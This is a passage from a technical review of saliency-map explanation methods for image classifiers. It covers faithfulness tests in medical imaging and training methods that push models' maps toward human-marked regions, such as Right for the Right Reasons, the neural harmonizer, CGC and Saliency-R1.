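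| SmoothGrad | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes |
| XRAI | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |

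XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions, was the only method to beat the average reference. It scored 0.224 against 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.519 against 0.465 for pneumonia. Networks trained to locate the disease scored higher, at 0.404 and 0.596. XRAI's maps also didn't change enough when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so its good localisation is weak evidence about what the classifier had learned.

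Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' randomisation test, although its maps had hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. A lenient threshold may explain the difference. To pass, the map after randomisation had to be less similar to the original than the maps of two different patients are to each other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that traces edges gives similar maps for different patients, and a small change can be enough to pass. For pneumonia, guided backpropagation localised the disease about equally well with trained and random weights, which is hard to reconcile with its maps being useful explanations.

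Consistency between networks is also ambiguous. Two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. A map that did not depend on the network at all would be perfectly consistent. Arun and colleagues recognise that explanations need not agree across models, but still treat some agreement as desirable.

Both chest X-ray studies used convolutional networks and explanation methods from around 2020. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied the same kinds of test to X-rays of the arm and shoulder, and again no method met all four criteria. Plain gradients and both versions of integrated gradients passed the randomisation test, whereas all three had failed it for pneumothorax. A method's results for one part of the body may therefore not hold for another.

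### Breast MRI and the choice of faithfulness test

Newer medical models often use transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined how the design of a deletion test affects the ranking of explanation methods for such a model. The researchers used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The model was only 57% accurate, although it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest (AUROC 0.81).

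Three versions of the test filled the missing patches with a value far below the scan's normal range ("black"), one far above it ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth blocked the model's attention to the patches, so nothing had to fill the hole. These are the areas under the deletion curve for three of the methods and a random order, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention blocked |
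|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Gradient attention rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients. HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but keeps the gradient at each position instead of averaging it. HiResCAM seemed no better than random removal when the researchers used black patches, but it was clearly better when they blocked attention. The black patches probably disrupted the model so much that their location hardly mattered.

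The researchers emphasise that the top-ranked method changes with the fill. However, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout differ by much less than the margins of error, so the tests don't really separate the two. The change in how far the methods score above chance is more convincing.

The class being explained mattered even more for Grad-CAM. Some attention maps don't refer to any class, so for a fair comparison the researchers also averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and the method fell from joint first to last among those compared in this way. Evaluators should therefore compare maps for one class separately from maps for no particular class.

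When only the first 30% of removals were scored, gradient attention rollout did better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), but the difference was again within the margins of error. The study didn't vary the size of the removed pieces. For transformers, the researchers favour blocking attention rather than filling patches. They also recommend testing faithfulness numerically before anyone interprets the maps clinically. In a malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, even though their average deletion scores differed considerably.

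*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, an earlier paper on the same type of model, shows why a radiologist's approval can't replace such a test. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The paper favours the transformer's attention maps, but its comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. In the breast MRI study, which kept the model the same, attention from the last layer had a worse deletion score than class-specific Grad-CAM (0.407 against 0.336).

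### Brain tumours and the tissue around them

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested explanation methods on 859 brain MRI slices with outlined tumours, using a classifier that was 97.9% accurate. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, keeps the main spatial patterns in the gradients, which Grad-CAM averages away, and combines a coarse layer with a finer one. Its maps peaked inside the tumour in 43.3% of slices, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM.

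Even so, the median energy share was only 4.8%. Because the tumours are small, the researchers also report lift, the energy share divided by that of a uniform map. SVD-Fusion CAM had a median lift of 2.31. The results varied by tumour type:

| Tumour | Average share of image | Lift | Hits using one layer | Hits using two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 3.86% | 1.73 | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 4.20 | 53.4% | 75.1% |
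| Pituitary tumour | 1.41% | 1.70 | 7.3% | 27.7% |

Scores for pituitary tumours are low because the tumours are small relative to the grid of the classifier's last layer. The grid is 8 by 8, and the average pituitary tumour fills less than one cell, so a map from that layer will often peak outside the tumour however good the method is. Adding the finer layer nearly quadrupled the hit rate.

Size can't explain the difference between gliomas and meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so most of the visible evidence lies inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use the swelling around them or the way they push other structures aside. If so, a faithful map would score lower for showing medically relevant context. The researchers didn't test this, and the irregular shape of gliomas could also contribute.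 They could test the role of swelling directly by altering it, leaving the tumour intact, and checking whether the classifier's glioma score falls.

LayerCAM's results are another reason not to rely on localisation alone. It had the highest hit rate of the existing methods in the pointing game, at 30.7%, but its maps mostly showed the structure of the image. When the researchers randomised only the classifier's final stage, LayerCAM's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.28 for SVD-Fusion CAM.

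The faithfulness scores for SVD-Fusion CAM were mixed. The two-layer version had the best average insertion score (0.847), but its deletion score was worse than that of the one-layer version (0.510 against 0.453). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the test, because replacing brain tissue produces images unlike any the classifier has seen. The concern is reasonable, but the insertion test uses artificial images too, so it remains unclear which score to believe.

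### What a hospital can conclude from a high overlap score

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports high scores against radiologists' outlines on 912 images, with a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91. These scores suggest that, on similar scans, the heatmap usually falls on the tumour and might help a radiologist find it. When the three radiologists in the study used the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they had already assessed every scan without a heatmap, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement. A trial that randomises which scans come with heatmaps would separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of familiarity.

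The overlap score doesn't show that the classifier depends on the tumour, or that the heatmap will look wrong when the classifier fails. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to detect. The changes lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps.

Reviews of selected maps can also be too reassuring. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, but noted that 9% of them highlighted visible artefacts. All 100 came from correct classifications, so the review didn't cover heatmaps for the classifier's errors.

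Further checks depend on what the heatmap is for. If a manufacturer presents it as showing where the disease is, a regulator should judge it as a detector and compare it with the average reference, a second panel of radiologists and a network trained on outlines. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network from the start when the goal is to locate disease.

If the manufacturer presents the heatmap as the reason for the diagnosis, the regulator needs evidence from tests that change the model and the image. Randomising the model's weights can reveal whether a heatmap method mostly traces anatomy. For pneumothorax software, evaluators could digitally remove the chest tube from X-rays and see whether the score drops. They should also report how many cases the software detects among patients without a tube, matched for the size of the pneumothorax, since larger ones are more likely to have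 been treated. Results from another hospital with different scanners would help show whether the software relies on scanner marks, which an outline of the lung cannot test.

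## Training models to match human regions

Developers can also train a model so that its saliency map matches an expert's outline. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes, for example, they can penalise it whenever its map highlights anything outside the radiologist's outline. This will probably move the map towards the outline, but the classifier may still rely on the tubes.

### A penalty for importance in the wrong place

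The usual approach adds a second term to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i \notin G} s_i^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, $s_i$ is the map's importance at pixel $i$, $G$ is the human region, and $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts relative to the labels. If a boat classifier's map highlights the water, each of those pixels adds to the loss.

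Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a penalty of this kind in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People mark the irrelevant pixels, and $s_i$ is the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to pixel $i$. Ross and colleagues didn't reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a network's gradients are often small when it is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Training needs a new map for each annotated image at every step, and gradients were fast enough to compute for this. On small images of digits, a gradient map took 0.000045 seconds and a LIME map took 1.54 seconds.

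The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set because researchers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out images. If those images contain the same shortcut, the most accurate network may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size. With a much larger $\lambda$, their network did no better than guessing.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. A network penalised for gradients in the squares was about 96% accurate on the test images, as accurate as the same design is on digits without squares. Because the test shades were random, this accuracy shows that the network did not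 depend on them, regardless of what its saliency maps showed.

The penalty can work with few annotations. In one experiment, either of two rules could classify a set of tiny coloured images, but an ordinary network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels behind that rule as irrelevant made the network learn the other rule. Marking 50 images (0.2% of the training set) was enough if every training step included some of them.

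### A changed model or only a changed map

The penalty can fall in two ways. The boat classifier may stop using the water, or it may continue to use the water in a way that the explanation method no longer detects. Suppose the water contributes

$$c(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(w-0.5)}}$$

to the boat score, where $w$ is the amount of water in view, from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the steepness of the response. With $k = 2$, the gradient at $w = 1$ is 0.39, and removing all the water lowers the contribution by 0.46. With $k = 20$, the gradient is 0.0009, but removing the water lowers the contribution by almost 1. Training that raised $k$ from 2 to 20 would nearly eliminate the penalty while doubling the classifier's reliance on the water.

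To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers need to change the image and measure what happens to the answers. They can replace the water in test photographs with sand, leave the boats alone, and calculate the fall in accuracy:

$$D_{\text{out}} = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{outside altered}}$$

They should do this for both the penalised network and one trained the same way without the penalty. If the penalised network has a smaller $D_{\text{out}}$, it relies less on the water. If its map has moved onto the boat but $D_{\text{out}}$ is the same, it still relies on the water as much as the unpenalised network does. Altering the boat instead gives a matching figure, $D_{\text{in}}$, which helps distinguish reduced reliance on the water from a greater tolerance of altered images in general.

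### Accuracy and agreement with ClickMe

Natural photographs rarely come with a marked shortcut, so later work used maps of what people consider important. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues first measured how well 84 existing networks matched the ClickMe maps, in which players painted over the parts of an object that identify it. They computed a plain gradient map for each image, took its rank correlation with the human map, and divided by the agreement between two halves of the players (0.66).

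DenseNet121 had the best match, 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The match declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, had a match of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Half of the 84 networks did no better than the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is mostly a blob in the centre.

In a 2025 comparison of hundreds of networks, Linsley and colleagues found the same decline beyond a certain accuracy. The best match came from a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human maps. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 38%, partly because the 2025 study smoothed the gradients. Adversarial training also discourages sensitivity to tiny pixel changes, so some of the improvement may come from less speckled maps rather than more human-like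 features.

The same doubt applies to the decline. Gradient maps could be a poorer guide to newer networks, which would lower the match even if those networks used the same parts of the image as people. Fel and colleagues have evidence against this from an experiment that doesn't use the networks' saliency maps. They showed 199 people photographs in which only some of the features marked by Clicktionary players were visible, and asked them to decide quickly whether each contained an animal. They then tested the networks on the photographs and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more features appeared. More accurate networks again tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 was the closest to people of the ordinary networks.

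### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues' remedy, the neural harmonizer, trains a network on the human maps directly. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{l} \left\lVert z(P_l(s))^+ - z(P_l(h))^+ \right\rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

where $s$ is the network's gradient map, $h$ is the human map and $P_l$ shrinks and blurs a map to scale $l$, so that the two have to agree in broad outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ gives each map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean. The last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, as in much ordinary training. Whereas Ross and colleagues only pushed importance away from marked regions, the harmonizer also pulls it towards the places people chose. Images without a human map contribute only to the classification term.

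Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes this as training a network to be right for the right reasons. The work was motivated partly by the finding that saliency maps had done little to help people understand models in complex cases. One possible reason was that the models' reasoning differed too much from people's.

The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's match with ClickMe from 28.7% to 72.6%. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy also rose by 4%, so the trade-off between accuracy and agreement isn't inevitable. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained in agreement but hardly in accuracy.

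The higher match is weak evidence that the transformer uses different features, because the training optimised the same kind of gradient map that the researchers then scored. In the experiment with partly visible photographs, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible features much as people's did. This is better evidence, because the loss didn't require it. Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonized networks are better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The training evidently changed the networks and not only their maps. But the partly visible photographs replaced the background with scrambled noise, so they test only whether a network can use the features people marked. Finding out whether it still uses the water when water is in view would require measuring $D_{\text{out}}$.

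### Better agreement without human maps

Agreement can also improve without training on human maps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, trained eleven networks of the same design on different mixtures of two goals. The discriminative goal is to name the class of an image, and the generative goal is to learn which images are probable. A weight $\alpha$ sets the mixture, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$.

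The network trained with $\alpha = 1$ never learns to classify, so its poor match is unsurprising and the comparison between 0 and 0.3 is more informative. The researchers suggest that people look for features that separate categories, which favours a fairly discriminative mixture, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. In their five other comparisons with people, the best values of $\alpha$ were higher, from about 0.5 to 0.8, so no single mixture was the most human-like in every comparison.

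These networks also work on a compressed version of each image, and the researchers used a separate decoder to turn the saliency maps back into pixels. The decoder could affect how closely the maps resemble people's. Tests on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another provide evidence that the mixture changed the networks' behaviour. As $\alpha$ rose, the networks classified more of these images by shape, as people do, and the networks with the best mixtures chose the shape close to 70% of the time.

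Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, avoided human maps for a different reason. A network might recognise a dog by its face, or by its fur and tail, and either would be a valid explanation, so they saw no well-defined correct map to train on. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), instead requires the map to move with the image. If the dog shifts left, the highlighted region should too.

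For image $x_i$, let $T_i$ be a random crop, resizing or flip, and let $g$ produce the Grad-CAM map for the class the network predicts. The extra loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}\left(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i))\right)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}\left(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j))\right)/\tau\right)}$$

The numerator compares the transformed map with the map of the transformed image, using cosine similarity. The denominator also includes the maps of other images in the batch, so a model that produced the same central blob for every image would score badly. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar maps from dissimilar ones.

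On ImageNet, CGC raised the share of a ResNet-50 network's heatmap inside the object's box from 54.8% to 71.8%, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. ImageNet boxes cover about half the image on average, so the ordinary network's maps scored little better than uniform ones would. Pillai and colleagues say they assume that Grad-CAM is truthful, and they describe their goal as tuning a model to be explainable by a given method. If the assumption is wrong, the tuning could raise the maps' scores without making them more accurate about the model.

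### Brain tumours and CGC

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested CGC on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the training never used the outlines. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC on five different splits of the patients, keeping each patient's slices together so that no one appeared in both the training and the test data.

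To test faithfulness, they used insertion, deletion and a third score called IROF, which divides the image into superpixels and removes them in order of importance. The averages over the five divisions were:

| Measure | Better | Without CGC | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing-game hits | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Energy share | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
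| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the faithfulness scores did not consistently improve. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. Both scores would rise like this if the network stayed more confident when parts of an image were missing, even if its maps were no more faithful. Such a difference in confidence can affect any comparison of these scores between two networks.

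The results for individual tumour types are also mixed. For meningiomas, insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 while deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92 but IROF worsened from 0.42 to 0.39. Pituitary tumours had the weakest localisation, with hits rising from 7.1% to only 12.7%, although both networks classified more than 94% of them correctly.

The overall faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 across the five divisions, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. Akter and colleagues also used a single random seed and didn't measure how consistently the maps moved with the images, which is the property CGC trains. Some of the random crops kept as little as 8% of a slice and may have cut out the tumour entirely. The researchers reasonably conclude only that better localisation doesn't establish better faithfulness,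 and that each should be tested separately.

The dataset makes this caution more important. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified its tumours with high accuracy without information about the tumours themselves. They attribute this to how radiologists selected the slices. For instance, a pituitary tumour lies at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one will also show the anatomy around it. A classifier could be about 94% accurate largely because of such cues, and a map that consistently highlighted them would satisfy CGC's loss.

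Akter and colleagues could edit the test slices to find out whether CGC changed the classifier. If they replaced each tumour with healthy-looking tissue and both networks remained equally accurate, the maps would have moved onto tumours that neither network's predictions depended on. They could also insert a tumour of one type into a slice typical of another, to see whether each network's prediction matches the tumour or the rest of the slice.

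### Rewarding a vision-language model for its maps

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied the idea to a model that answers questions about images and writes out its reasoning first. Their main experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For each question, the model generates eight responses, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{saliency}}$$

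where $R_{\text{saliency}}$ is the energy share inside a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. A response therefore earns more if it is correct, has the required layout and comes with a map concentrated in the box. The training set had 8,080 questions.

To make maps quickly enough for training, the researchers add up each image patch's direct contributions to the words of the answer through the words of the reasoning, leaving out indirect influences. In deletion tests on the smaller model, the basic version of these maps matched or beat most of the alternatives. But that model had not yet been trained on the saliency reward, and the maps may become less faithful once training rewards the maps themselves.

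In the larger model, energy share rose from 19.3% to 30.1% and pointing-game hits from 24.5% to 38.6%. Training without the saliency reward still raised the scores to 25.3% and 32.6%, more than half of each gain. Learning to reason and answer correctly was apparently enough to bring the maps considerably closer to the boxes.

The saliency reward improved the model's answers by an average of 1.5 points across nine benchmarks, and a model trained on that reward alone came within 0.6 points of the full version. A reward that changed only the maps probably wouldn't improve the answers, so this is fairly good evidence that the model itself changed.

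Gong and colleagues also tested what the model relied on by adding random noise inside or outside the boxes. Under the published column headings, accuracy would rise as the noise became stronger, so two of the headings seem to be in the wrong order. With those two exchanged, the accuracies (%) are:

| Noise added | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Weaker, inside the boxes | 60.8 | 58.0 |
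| Stronger, inside the boxes | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Weaker, outside the boxes | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Stronger, outside the boxes | 55.4 | 59.0 |

Adding noise inside the boxes lowered Saliency-R1's accuracy by 16.4 and 25.5 points, compared with 10.0 and 20.3 for the original model. Saliency-R1 started 3.6 points ahead but became less accurate than the original. The training seems to have increased the model's reliance on the marked regions rather than its sensitivity to noise in general, because it kept its lead in a separate test with noise over the whole image.

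Gong and colleagues also state that background noise harms Saliency-R1 less than it harms the original model, but their figures don't support this under either order of the headings. In the corrected order, background noise lowered Saliency-R1's scores by 8.0 and 15.4 points and the original's by 6.9 and 15.4. In the terms used for the boats, $D_{\text{in}}$ rose but $D_{\text{out}}$ didn't fall, so the model became more dependent on the right region but no less dependent on the rest.

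The test also compares Saliency-R1 with a model without the additional training. Repeating the test on the version trained without the saliency reward would show how much of the extra reliance comes from rewarding the maps and how much from rewarding correct answers.
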